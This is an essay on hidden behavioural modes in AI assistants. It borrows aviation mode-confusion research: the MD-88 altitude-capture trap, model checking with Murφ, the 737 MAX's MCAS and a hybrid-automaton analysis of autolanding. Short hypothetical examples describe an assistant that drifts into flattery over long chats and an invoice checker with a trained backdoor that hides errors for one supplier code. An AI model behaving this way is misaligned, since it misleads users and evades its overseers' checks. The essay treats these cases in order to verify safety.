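# Hidden behavioural modes in AI assistants and how to verify safety when they switch

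## What a mode is and when it is hidden

An AI assistant is a language model that a company has trained to answer people in conversation. Its behaviour can change during a conversation. Its judgement may get worse over many messages, the company may switch the conversation to a different model, or a phrase may trigger a behaviour the model learned in training. Often nothing on the screen shows the change. Aviation researchers have studied a similar problem since the early 1990s, when pilots were repeatedly surprised by what their autopilots did, and much of their vocabulary also applies to chatbots.

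A mode is a range of system states within which the same input gets the same kind of response. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control for a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box. Someone starts a film on the recorder, the telephone rings, and they press "mute". Nothing happens, because the remote is still in video-recorder mode, where the mute button has no effect. "Mute" would have worked if they had pressed "TV" first. The remote has no display and its buttons do not stay down, so the only record of the mode is the viewer's memory of which device they last selected.

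### The state of an assistant

An assistant has no such buttons, so its modes are harder to identify. In one invented conversation, a woman asks about import duties, describes her plan to leave her job and sell ceramics, and writes, "What do you think of my plan?" The assistant lists two costs she has left out. In another, she discusses the same plan with the assistant for four hours, growing steadily more excited, and then asks the same question word for word. The assistant replies that she is ready and that the doubters lack her vision. If the assistant regularly responds with flattery after the long history and criticism after the short one, the two histories put it in different modes.

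The language model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same in both conversations, but the context differs. The context is the text from which the model computes its reply. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its programming interface stateless, meaning that a developer's program normally sends the whole conversation again with each new message. The developer can write the earlier assistant turns instead of using Claude's. The context also includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually does not see), documents, tool results and, as Anthropic notes, tool definitions. Many products also insert memory, which is notes saved from earlier conversations.

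The context can differ a lot from the transcript on the user's screen. Chat interfaces may drop the oldest messages first, as Anthropic says of its own. Compaction instead replaces older turns with a summary, which Claude writes on the server according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. OpenAI offers a version that returns an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer who has saved every message still cannot read the whole state.

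The provider also decides which model receives the context. The state is therefore a pair (*m*, *c*), where *m* is the model in use and *c* is the context. The reply is drawn at random from the probability distribution that *m* assigns to possible replies given *c*. Because replies are random, the definition of a mode refers to the same kind of response rather than the exact same response.

### A mode is a grouping that someone chooses

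Two long conversations almost never share an identical context, so an analyst can't examine an assistant's states one by one and has to group them. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) give a rigorous way to do this in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*. They first reduce the description of a system to the aspects that matter for safety. Two histories then belong to the same mode if the system can do the same things and can refuse the same things from that point on, however much the histories themselves differ.

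Whether a grouping of states is good depends on the user's task. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) shows this with a toy machine that has five states. When the user triggers an event in state 1, the machine goes to state 2 if a condition C1 is true and to state 3 if it is false. Every route ends in state 5. A user who only wants to reach state 5 can group all the routes together and ignore C1. A user who must pass through state 3 on the way needs to know C1 before acting, so this grouping is too coarse for them.

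Grouping an assistant's contexts by length may work for predicting cost but be useless for predicting whether the assistant will endorse a dangerous plan. One can check a grouping by taking two contexts from the same group, adding the same message to both, and comparing many replies on the behaviour being predicted. If the replies keep differing, the group needs splitting. But Degani and colleagues assume that the machine's behaviour is known and that each state and input produces exactly one response. A language model meets neither assumption in practice, so its modes are hypotheses with an error rate, whereas an engineer could determine an autopilot's modes from its design.

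### Mental models, mode confusion and annunciation

People who operate a machine have a mental model of how it behaves. According to *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999), these models tend to be fairly simple, and an analyst can extract a generic one from training manuals. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another, and acts on that belief.

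In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, about 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in a mode that applied their setting as 3,300 feet per minute. The cockpit did indicate the mode, so people can confuse modes even when they are not hidden. Such confusion is not rare. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots in which 73% of respondents had accidentally selected a wrong mode.

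Mode confusion can also go unnoticed for a while. Bredereke and Lankenau draw a small machine and a mental model of it that lacks one of its modes. The model stops matching the machine at the second input, but their outputs don't differ until the fourth. A chatbot user could similarly act on several answers before one looked odd.

Under this definition, a user who knows they can't predict what the machine will do is not confused, because nothing it does contradicts their mental model. The general warning that chatbots make mistakes works a little like this. It is consistent with almost any answer, so it gives the user very little to act on.

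The usual remedy is mode annunciation, which tells the user which mode is active and when it changes. Airliners show the active modes at the top of the main flight display. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, argue that a display should also show what the system does in the current mode, what its goals are there and what will make it leave. A label alone only helps users avoid mistaking the current mode, but *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, also traces mode problems to difficulty in understanding and predicting how the mode behaves.

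### Hidden modes

A hidden mode is one that is missing from the documentation, not shown to the user, or both. Degani and Andre describe an undisplayed mode that Degani encountered while driving on a rainy night. He set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control. On the exit ramp, he lifted his foot to coast. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty. The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged and overridden. A driver who had memorised the manual but forgotten setting the speed could not have predicted what the car would do when he lifted his foot.

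The Boeing 737 MAX had a mode in which an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the tail surface. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pulling back on the control column stops the autopilot from making this movement but does not stop MCAS. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed five months later, supposedly did. A crew can know that a mode exists without knowing that the aircraft is in it, though Barshi and colleagues also stress that the pilots' confusion began before MCAS activated.

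Joshi and colleagues describe a systematic search for undisplayed modes. For each control, the analyst works out how using it will change the system's state, then checks whether the pilot can see everything needed to predict that change. In their example system, the effect of one switch depended on a setting that appeared only on the copilot's display, though they thought this case was probably harmless. An AI assistant would fail the same test almost everywhere, because a user about to press "send" usually cannot see the system prompt, the compaction summary or the exact model. With so many hidden modes, it is more useful to ask which ones matter for safety.

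### Where hidden modes come from

Some hidden modes arise from the conversation itself. Suppose a man spends three hundred messages preparing a lawsuit against his neighbour. Early on, the assistant points out that his evidence is thin. After drafting dozens of angry letters in his voice, it treats each new grievance as proof. Nobody chose this change; the accumulated text caused it. This is an example of persona drift, a shift away from the trained assistant character that researchers have measured inside models. The man can see much of the text that causes the drift, but he may not recognise it as a cause.

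A provider can also build the switch into its software. For example, a pharmacist might ask about maximum doses all morning and get exact figures. Then one question about overdoses triggers a safety filter, and the software passes the rest of the conversation to a more restricted model, an arrangement known as a fallback. The window shows the same product name, but the answers now leave out figures, with no indication that anything is missing. Nobody could tell from the transcript what happened, but the provider's logs would show it.

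The remaining origin is training, which can leave a behaviour in the weights that appears only in response to a trigger. For example, an assistant that checks invoices might reliably flag errors, except on invoices with a certain supplier code, where it always reports none. The user can read the code but has no reason to suspect it, and the provider may have no reason to either if an outsider tampered with the training data.

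A mode can have more than one of these origins. For example, compaction is the provider's mechanism, but a summary that omits the user's early doubts changes the conversation the model receives, which may change its replies.

### Testing and verification

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and examining the outputs, so it covers only a sample of the system's behaviour. Suppose 1,000 conversations, drawn at random from ordinary use, contain no dangerous answer. If *p* is the true share of conversations with such an answer, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* passes roughly 0.3%. The clean result is therefore compatible with a rate of about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 a day for a service with a million daily conversations. This figure holds only for conversations like those in the sample. If none of them ran for a week or contained the supplier code,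 the test gives no information about conversations that do.

Verification is a claim about all the behaviour of a model of the system, where "model" means a formal description, not a language model. In model checking, a program searches every reachable state of that description for violations of a stated property. Rushby and colleagues contrast this with simulators, which do not cover all possible scenarios. Model checkers could already explore many millions of states in 1999.

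Joshi and colleagues tried to list every way a flight guidance system could enter its default roll mode. They started with nineteen known ways and tried to prove there were no others. When the proof failed, they found two more. None of the twenty-one was surprising in retrospect, but people familiar with the design had not listed them all.

An assistant's raw state space is far too large for such a search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 possible twenty-token messages. A verified claim about an assistant must therefore be about something much smaller, such as a few modes with rules for switching between them, or a hybrid automaton, in which quantities also change continuously within each mode.

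Call the formal description *M* and the real system *S*. A proof that no behaviour of *M* crosses a safety limit carries over to *S* if every behaviour of *S* also occurs in *M*. Extra behaviours in *M* that *S* never shows may cause false alarms, but they don't void the guarantee. A single behaviour of *S* that *M* lacks can void it. For example, an engineer working from a description of the 737 MAX that omitted MCAS could correctly prove that pulling back on the column always stops the motor from trimming the nose down, but the real aircraft would not behave that way. For an assistant, the missing behaviour is likely to come from a mode that nobody has found yet. Rushby and colleagues note that their own method, which compares the machine with a description of the operator's mental model, is also only as good as that description.

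### Four questions for every case

We can compare cockpits and chat windows by asking the same four questions about each. What were the modes, and what switched them? Who could see the switch? What safety limit was at stake? What could have detected the behaviour or kept it within bounds?

In Degani's car, the cruise control was engaged but overridden, and it became active again when the car slowed to 40 miles per hour on the ramp. Nobody could predict this because the car had no indicator. The limit was a safe speed for the curve at the end of the ramp. A dashboard light would have revealed the mode, and automatically cancelling the set speed after several minutes of override would have prevented the jolt even for a driver who never looked at the light.

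## The MD-88 altitude capture surprise, reproduced by model checking

Airline pilots ran into a harder version of the cruise-control problem during a NASA study, in which twenty-two crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of two related airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88. Aircraft strayed from their assigned altitude five times. Everett Palmer of NASA described one of these cases in 1995, and it has become a common test case for methods of finding mode confusion. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, showed that a program could find the same sequence of events in a fraction of a second from a description a few dozen lines long.

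### What happened in the simulator

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical-speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets with a wheel. In airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps a chosen speed, and in altitude hold, it stays level. If the pilot has armed a separate setting, altitude capture, the aircraft levels off at the altitude shown in a window on the control panel. Otherwise it keeps climbing.

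The autopilot also has a fourth pitch mode, labelled ALT CAP on the display. It enters this mode without a pilot command when the aircraft nears the target altitude, so that the aircraft levels off smoothly. At the same moment, the autopilot disarms the capture setting, and from then on only ALT CAP will stop the climb.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells the incident from Palmer's account. The crew had broken off a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when they were cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000, which armed the altitude capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the airspeed button, and the capture stayed armed. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed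 wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical-speed mode with no capture armed to stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft went through its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded. In real traffic, controllers might have assigned that airspace to another aircraft.

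The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed. The autopilot disarmed it as a normal part of levelling off, and when the captain then turned the wheel, he cancelled the mode that had taken over. If he had turned the wheel a second earlier, the aircraft would simply have climbed to 5,000 feet faster.

The display showed the change, with one window going from "ALT" to blank and another showing "ALT CAP". Nobody could have read this in a tenth of a second, but the first window stayed blank until the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, at least about thirteen seconds later. That window also goes blank during every normal capture, so the blank indicated a problem only when the other window showed the vertical speed label.

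### The autopilot and the pilot as state machines

A finite-state machine is a list of states with rules that give the next state after each event. Rushby's model of the autopilot tracks only which of the four pitch modes is active and whether the capture is armed. He left out speeds, altitudes and dial settings because he only wanted to know how the modes change. Four of the six events are pilot actions, and the other two are the aircraft getting near the target altitude and reaching it.

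The pilot's machine is smaller. Rushby couldn't know what any particular pilot believed, so he wrote down a plausible set of beliefs. The modelled pilot believes that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs and that the capture setting controls whether the climb has a limit. The pilot also believes that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot disarms it. To represent the capture setting, the machine only has to record whether the pilot expects a capture. It has no ALT CAP mode, which isn't necessarily a flaw, because a pilot may know about ALT CAP and regard it as the means of carrying out the capture.

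| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects airspeed | airspeed | no change | no change |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no change | no change |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | altitude hold | no change | no change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | no change | reverses | reverses |
| Aircraft nears the target | ALT CAP, if armed | no | no change |
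| Aircraft reaches the target | altitude hold, if armed or in ALT CAP | no | no |

The two machines agree if the pilot expects a capture exactly when the autopilot is going to perform one. Write *e* for the pilot's expectation, *a* for "the capture is armed" and *p* for the pitch mode. The condition is then

*e* = (*a* or *p* = ALT CAP)

and it has to hold in every state the combined system can reach. Computer scientists call such a condition an invariant.

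### The search for a disagreement

Rushby gave both machines and the invariant to Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program from Stanford University. A combined state consists of a pitch mode, the capture setting and the pilot's expectation, so there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The program begins in a starting state and applies every event that can occur there. It records each new state and repeats the process from it. The search stops when it finds a state that breaks the invariant or when there are no new states left. It must stop eventually because the number of states is finite. A person could check 16 states by hand, but the same search works on far larger designs.

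After 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, Murφ printed this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a capture? | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | no | no | yes |
| Pilot presses the capture button | vertical speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | ALT CAP | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | yes | **no** |

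This is a simplified version of the captain's mistake. As the aircraft nears the target altitude, the capture setting is already off, but the pilot still expects a capture. This mismatch is harmless as long as ALT CAP is going to stop the climb. It becomes a problem when the pilot does something that was safe earlier in the climb.

Rushby and colleagues also drew the comparison as diagrams, which make the fault easier to see. The pilot's machine has three states (no capture, capture active, altitude hold), and the autopilot's has four because it has two capture states. When they merged those two, the diagrams matched except for one extra arrow in the autopilot's, which showed that selecting vertical speed or airspeed could lead from "capture active" to "no capture".

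Rushby's description allows some impossible flights, such as one that reaches the target altitude and only afterwards gets near it. He left these in on purpose, since extra behaviour can at worst cause false alarms. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether his rules matched the real autopilot. However, a crew in a realistic simulator had already followed the same path, which is the evidence that the rules capture something real.

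### Three repairs

Palmer and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson had found the same trap earlier by reviewing a formal description by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. When Rushby made this change and reran the search, Murφ found a new disagreement after only two events. The pilot arms the capture and then presses altitude hold to stay level for a while. The repaired autopilot disarms the capture, which the original design would have left armed, but the pilot still expects it to work when the climb resumes. Leveson and Palmer's own version had the same fault, which their manual review had not reported, though they had warned that the repair might interfere with other goals of the system.

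Rushby next let altitude hold suspend the capture instead of cancelling it. Murφ then found a scenario in which the pilot arms the capture, gets near the target altitude and presses the button again to cancel the capture. The capture setting turns off and the pilot stops expecting a capture, but the autopilot is already in ALT CAP and levels off anyway.

For the last repair, Rushby made the autopilot ignore the capture button during ALT CAP. Murφ then explored seven states and reported no error. The states were the three ordinary pitch modes, each with capture armed or not, and ALT CAP with capture armed.

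This result depends on a generous assumption about the pilot. Rushby's restriction blocks the whole event, including the change in the pilot's expectation, so the simulated pilot never presses the button during ALT CAP. A real pilot could easily press it and wrongly believe that the capture is off. The proof would apply to a cockpit where the button physically locks in ALT CAP, or to pilots who know that it does nothing in that mode, which the mental model originally ignored. Rushby said that the best repair was not obvious and that he had chosen this one for simplicity.

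He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event called "whoops", which can reverse the pilot's expectation at any time. Murφ found many disagreements. He then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. He required agreement only right after a pilot's action, since that is when the pilot needs to predict what the aircraft will do. Murφ found no errors.

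No run took more than a quarter of a second, so checking a design change took almost no effort once someone had written the two descriptions. Rushby found two of the three faults only because he kept checking after the obvious repair.

### Larger systems

A better-informed pilot could have avoided the trap in the MD-88. *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (Rushby, 2001) describes a trap in the Boeing 737 autopilot that knowledge could hardly have helped a pilot avoid. Suppose the aircraft is climbing towards 27,000 feet and its autopilot starts the capture at 25,000. At 26,000 feet, the pilot dials in a new altitude. If it is 26,500 feet, the aircraft climbs to it and levels off. If it is 25,500, the aircraft descends to it. If it is 24,500, the aircraft climbs without limit.

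The autopilot compares the new altitude with the one at which the capture began, which the cockpit never displays. In 1989 a crew passing 26,500 feet was told to descend to 24,000 and dialled it in. The aircraft kept climbing slowly, and neither pilot noticed until it was at 28,500 feet and a controller asked for their altitude. Rushby concluded that no mental model based on what the pilot can see will predict this autopilot correctly. A pilot could in theory watch for the start of every capture and remember the altimeter reading, but he didn't consider that realistic. His analysis had to include some of the aircraft's motion, which he reduced to eleven altitude steps. Hybrid automata, covered in the next section, can describe the motion itself.

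Joshi and colleagues analysed the complete mode logic of a flight guidance system, which computes steering commands for the autopilot, rather than single traps. Nearly all of the system's variables are on/off settings or have only a few possible values, which suits model checking well. They used the model checker NuSMV together with PVS, which helps people construct logical proofs and is not limited by the number of states.

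They stated properties that they expected to be false and learned from how those properties failed, without describing a pilot's mental model. For example, they claimed that pressing a certain switch while the mode display was off would always lead to the default roll mode. The tools found an exception, in which someone presses the heading switch at the same moment. They also searched for pilot commands that the system silently ignores, which would include Rushby's blocked capture button.

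Their strongest result is a proof that any two different combinations of modes in their system produce different displays for the pilot. But the proof relies on a list of modes that leaves out the setting on the copilot's side that they had classed as hidden. The analysis was also partial, and it covered a representative specification rather than a system in service.

### When the display is not enough

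Rushby's light protects a pilot who reads it before every action. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports figures from Boeing researchers that suggest such pilots are unusual. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, and the main display briefly draws a green box around each change. According to Boeing's research, pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes. In a simulator experiment reported in 1995, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display announced each one normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

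Twelve pilots is a small sample, and the Boeing percentage doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. Someone who misses the green box may still read the label a minute later. But a safety argument can't rely on people noticing every announcement if they miss one in three.

A pilot who notices the label also needs to know what it implies. Air Facts Journal quotes a 2014 Flight Safety Foundation guide, which says that many pilots don't understand parts of the autopilot's modes well, partly because training emphasises pressing the right buttons. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro separates these two causes, poor mental models and poor information about the current state, and argues that they need different remedies.

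An alarm triggered by the aircraft's behaviour can alert pilots to a problem they might miss on a mode display. In 2007 the captain of a DC-9 reported that the first officer had knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold while cleaning the control panel with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet. In light turbulence neither pilot noticed the slow climb at first, but an alert went off at 34,250 feet and the first officer descended. That alert depended on altitude, so it would have worked whatever mode the autopilot was in. Boeing's designers instead tried to reduce the number of modes, and proposed a new system with only seven for the whole flight.

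### The undocumented case

The 737 MAX's documentation did not mention MCAS, the automatic nose-down function described earlier. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that Indonesia's transport safety committee, which investigated the Lion Air crash, said neither the flight manual nor crew training covered it. This absence "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems", according to the final report, quoted in The Independent. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was giving false readings. The crew unknowingly armed it when they retracted the flaps. It activated 21 times, and according to Barshi and colleagues the captain kept trimming the nose back up without ever mentioning it. Then he handed over the controls, and the first officer did not compensate enough. A mental model taken from that manual would not have included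 MCAS, so comparing it with an accurate description of the aircraft would have exposed the gap during design, which the manual alone could not have done. Boeing later updated the manuals and training, and limited MCAS so that two sensors must agree and the pilot can override it with the control column.

### Two objections

One objection is that a pilot's mental model may be impossible to write down. Bredereke and Lankenau agree that extracting one from an individual is notoriously difficult and expensive, and the model changes as the person learns and forgets. Experts also agree only partly on what a pilot must know. Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, describe a study that asked seven Airbus instructors and test pilots what a pilot must know about 268 possible mode transitions on the A340. Their ratings converged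 on some transitions and differed widely on others.

Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, replies that the individual's mental model is unnecessary. In his view, most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately", and a generic model built from the manual and the cockpit displays is enough to expose such a design. He proposes that the designer first check the design against the manual, then simplify the mental model as pilots do with experience, by dropping rare transitions and merging similar ones, and check again.

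Crow and colleagues describe a transition that pilots would be likely to drop. In the Airbus A320, an overspeed during descent could make the autopilot switch to a mode that heads for the selected altitude. On rare occasions during an approach, pilots had set that altitude above the aircraft in case they had to abandon the landing. If they then extended the flaps while flying too fast, the aircraft could start to climb when they expected it to descend. This happened several times in airline service, and Airbus then offered a different overspeed protection that keeps the autopilot in the same mode.

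Rushby's reply is a convincing defence of searching for faults. It gives less support to a claim that none remain, because a design that passes the check against one generic model may still surprise a pilot with different beliefs. He and his colleagues also chose the MD-88, A320 and 737 examples knowing what had gone wrong. The faults in the repaired MD-88 designs are better evidence, because nobody had reported them beforehand.

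The other objection is that removing mode confusion might not prevent many accidents. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), Bredereke and Lankenau attribute this objection to Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson, who blame a "knowledge gap", meaning that people perceive too little of what the system does to keep track of its mode. Bredereke and Lankenau answer that this is itself a mode confusion, caused by faulty observation. Their answer classifies the problem but doesn't show how many crashes a better mode design would prevent. Rushby concedes that his method doesn't cover overloaded attention or pilots who can't recall the right mental model.

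Accident reports usually name several causes. The crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in April 1994 drew much attention to mode confusion, and the US Federal Aviation Administration listed conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot as a contributing factor. At San Francisco in 2013, the pilot flying Asiana flight 214 unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, but US investigators also faulted how the crew handled the descent and monitored airspeed. The Lion Air report lists nine contributing factors, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports an investigator's remark that the crash would not have happened without all nine. If so, documenting MCAS could have been enough to prevent that accident despite the other eight factors, but that doesn't show how many future accidents the same remedy would prevent.

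### What an assistant would require

Rushby's method needs a transition table, a description of what the user expects and a rule for when the two match. The provider of an AI assistant could write all three today for the software around the model. The rules for handing a conversation to another model or summarising old messages are ordinary code that people at the company can read.

Suppose a user selects model A, and a filter then flags one message and passes the conversation to model B while the screen still shows A. The state must record which model is answering and which one the user believes is answering. The invariant is that these are the same whenever the user sends a message. A checker would find the violation almost at once, and the designer could then test repairs. One plausible repair is to return to model A after one reply, but if the next message is on the same topic, the filter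 may trigger again and the user will alternate between the two models. Rushby's second and third traces came from similar well-meant repairs.

Changes within the language model itself are harder to describe, because nobody wrote rules for them. Bredereke and Lankenau note that engineers may have to reverse-engineer a system that has no specification. For an assistant, an analyst could start by comparing replies, as described earlier, to sort conversation histories into candidate modes. The analyst would then need to run separate trials for each kind of event to find out which mode it leads to. Some researchers already learn state machines from records of AI agents at work, as a later section describes.

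Five candidate modes and ten kinds of event give a table with fifty cells. By the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 clean conversations, bounding the exception rate in one cell below about 1 percent takes 300 clean trials. Filling the table would take 15,000 trials, and each must start from a conversation that is already in the right mode, which may take hundreds of messages to reach.

Even then, the table would not support the kind of conclusion Murφ gives. If each step in a conversation independently has a 1 percent chance of departing from the table, a hundred-step conversation has a 63 percent chance of departing from it at least once. A search could still find dangerous paths worth testing on the real assistant. But if it found none, the analyst would have to report a probability that holds for conversations up to a certain length.

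The user's side may be easier to model, because Rushby's argument for generic mental models also applies here. An analyst could take expectations from the product's help pages, or state a simple one, such as that the assistant should read a business plan as critically in the fourth hour as in the first minute. One generic model would probably not be enough, though, because airline pilots train on a common manual, while many people who use an assistant have never read anything about how it works.

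## An automatic landing system verified as a hybrid automaton

Rushby left speed and altitude out of his description of the MD-88, but when an aircraft is a few metres above the runway, its speed matters as much as its mode. It is flying slowly, with its flaps far down and its engines idling, and whether the pilot can safely abandon the landing depends on its speed and how steeply it is descending. In 2002, researchers at Stanford University and NASA calculated the speeds and angles from which a large airliner can safely abandon a landing, and showed how to use the result to check a cockpit display. They described the aircraft as a hybrid automaton, which combines a list of modes with equations for the motion in each one.

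### The parts of a hybrid automaton

A thermostat is a convenient small example. Suppose one controls the temperature of a room while it is 10°C outside.

| Part | What it specifies | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | the separate settings | off, heating |
| Continuous variables | quantities that change smoothly | temperature *T*; time *c* since the last switch, in hours |
| Flow | how the variables change within a mode | off: d*T*/d*t* = −0.2(*T* − 10); heating: d*T*/d*t* = 0.2(40 − *T*); both: d*c*/d*t* = 1 |
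| Invariant | what must stay true while the mode lasts | off: *T* ≥ 18; heating: *T* ≤ 22 |
| Guard | when a jump to another mode may happen | off to heating: *T* ≤ 19; heating to off: *T* ≥ 21 |
| Reset | what happens to the variables at a jump | *T* keeps its value; *c* returns to 0 |

If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heating off, it cools at 2 degrees per hour. The guard allows the heating to start once the room reaches 19 degrees, and the invariant requires it to start by 18. The heating may start at any temperature in between, which could represent an inaccurate sensor. The timer has no effect yet, but an engineer could protect the boiler by adding "and *c* is at least ten minutes" to both guards.

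The reachable set is all the states the system can get to from its allowed starting states. For the thermostat, this is every temperature from 18 to 22 degrees, in either mode. If anything above 24 degrees is unsafe, the thermostat is safe, because the reachable set contains no unsafe states.

A program can't establish this by checking every temperature, as Murφ checked each of its few states, because there are infinitely many temperatures. Mazo (2020), in *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, notes that for some hybrid systems one can divide the states into finitely many groups whose members behave alike, and then search the groups. Such groups are hard to find when the equations describe an aircraft.

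### The limits in each flight mode

Just before touchdown, an airliner's automatic landing system enters a mode called flare, which slows the descent so that the wheels meet the runway gently. If there is debris on the runway or another aircraft is in the way, the pilot moves a lever to start a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Under the standard procedure, the pilot immediately raises the flaps from the Flaps-30 setting to Flaps-20, while the automatic throttle applies full thrust. Once the aircraft is climbing, the pilot raises the landing gear. The autopilot levels the aircraft off at a set altitude.

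In 1994 an Airbus A330 stalled during a test flight in Toulouse while its pilot was attempting a go-around with a simulated engine failure, and all seven people on board died. *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) attributes the stall to an unanticipated combination of aircraft and engine behaviour, automatic flight protections and confusing display indications.

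The original study is Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2002), in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*. It gives these limits for each mode:

| Mode | Speed | Flight-path angle | Angle of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | 55.6 to 87.5 m/s (108 to 170 knots) | −6° to 0° | −9° to 15° |
| Go-around, full thrust | 63.8 to 97.7 m/s (124 to 190 knots) | −6° to 0° | −8° to 12° |
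| Go-around, climbing | 63.8 to 97.7 m/s | 0° to 13.3° | −8° to 12° |
| Altitude hold | 63.8 to 97.7 m/s | −0.7° to 0.7° | −8° to 12° |

The flight-path angle is the angle between the aircraft's direction of motion and the horizontal. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. At touchdown the aircraft must also descend no faster than 1.829 metres per second, to protect the landing gear, and its nose must be between 0 and 12.9 degrees up, so that the tail doesn't hit the runway.

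The table shows the central problem. An aircraft in flare at 60 metres per second is within its limits, but if the pilot starts a go-around and raises the flaps at once, the minimum speed becomes 63.8 metres per second and the aircraft is too slow. The minimum rises because raising the flaps reduces lift. In the data Oishi and colleagues used, the lift coefficient at zero angle of attack falls from 0.82 to 0.42.

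The continuous variables are speed *v*, flight-path angle γ and altitude *h*. With mass *m*, thrust *F*, lift *L*, drag *D*, angle of attack α and gravity *g*, the flow is

*m* d*v*/d*t* = *F* cos α − *D* − *mg* sin γ

*mv* dγ/d*t* = *F* sin α + *L* − *mg* cos γ

d*h*/d*t* = *v* sin γ

The autopilot controls thrust and angle of attack. The pilot controls the flaps and landing gear, which alter lift and drag. A mode change alters the forces acting on the aircraft and the limits it has to respect. Speed, angle and altitude don't jump when the mode changes, so the resets leave them unchanged.

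### States that are within limits but already lost

A system can be within its limits but unable to stay there. Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*, give the example of an aircraft just above stall speed that is already descending steeply. The pilot may be unable to keep it from stalling or descending too fast.

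A car approaching a traffic light shows the same thing with simpler arithmetic. Oishi and colleagues assume a speed limit of 24 metres per second, a yellow light of 4 seconds, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and an intersection 10 metres long. The car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2. Suppose it is travelling at the speed limit when the light turns yellow. It covers 36 metres before the driver reacts and 72 more while braking, so it can stop in time only if it is at least 108 metres away. It can travel 96 metres before the light turns red, so it can clear the intersection only if it is at most 86 metres away. Between 86 and 108 metres, the driver has broken no rule but will run the red light whatever they do. At 12 metres per second this gap disappears, and from about 36 to 44 metres away the driver can safely stop or drive through.

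For the landing, the researchers had to find all such states at once. They started with the unsafe states, those outside the limits, and worked backwards in time to find the backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the aircraft will end up outside the limits even with the best possible control. Removing this set from the permitted states leaves the safe set, where some choice of thrust and angle of attack keeps the aircraft within its limits.

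The calculation uses a function *J*₀(*x*) that is positive when state *x* is within the limits and zero or negative when it is outside. One can think of it as a safety margin. The researchers then solved the equation

∂*J*/∂*t* + min(0, max over *u* of [∂*J*/∂*x* · *f*(*x*, *u*)]) = 0

backwards from *J*(*x*, 0) = *J*₀(*x*), where *f* stands for the equations of motion and *u* for the autopilot's inputs. The value *J*(*x*, −*t*) is the smallest margin the aircraft will have during the next *t* seconds if the autopilot protects it as well as possible. The "max" represents the autopilot choosing its best input. The "min" ensures that the margin can only shrink as the calculation looks further ahead, so a later recovery can't cancel out a moment when the aircraft was outside its limits. States where *J* is zero or less are already lost.

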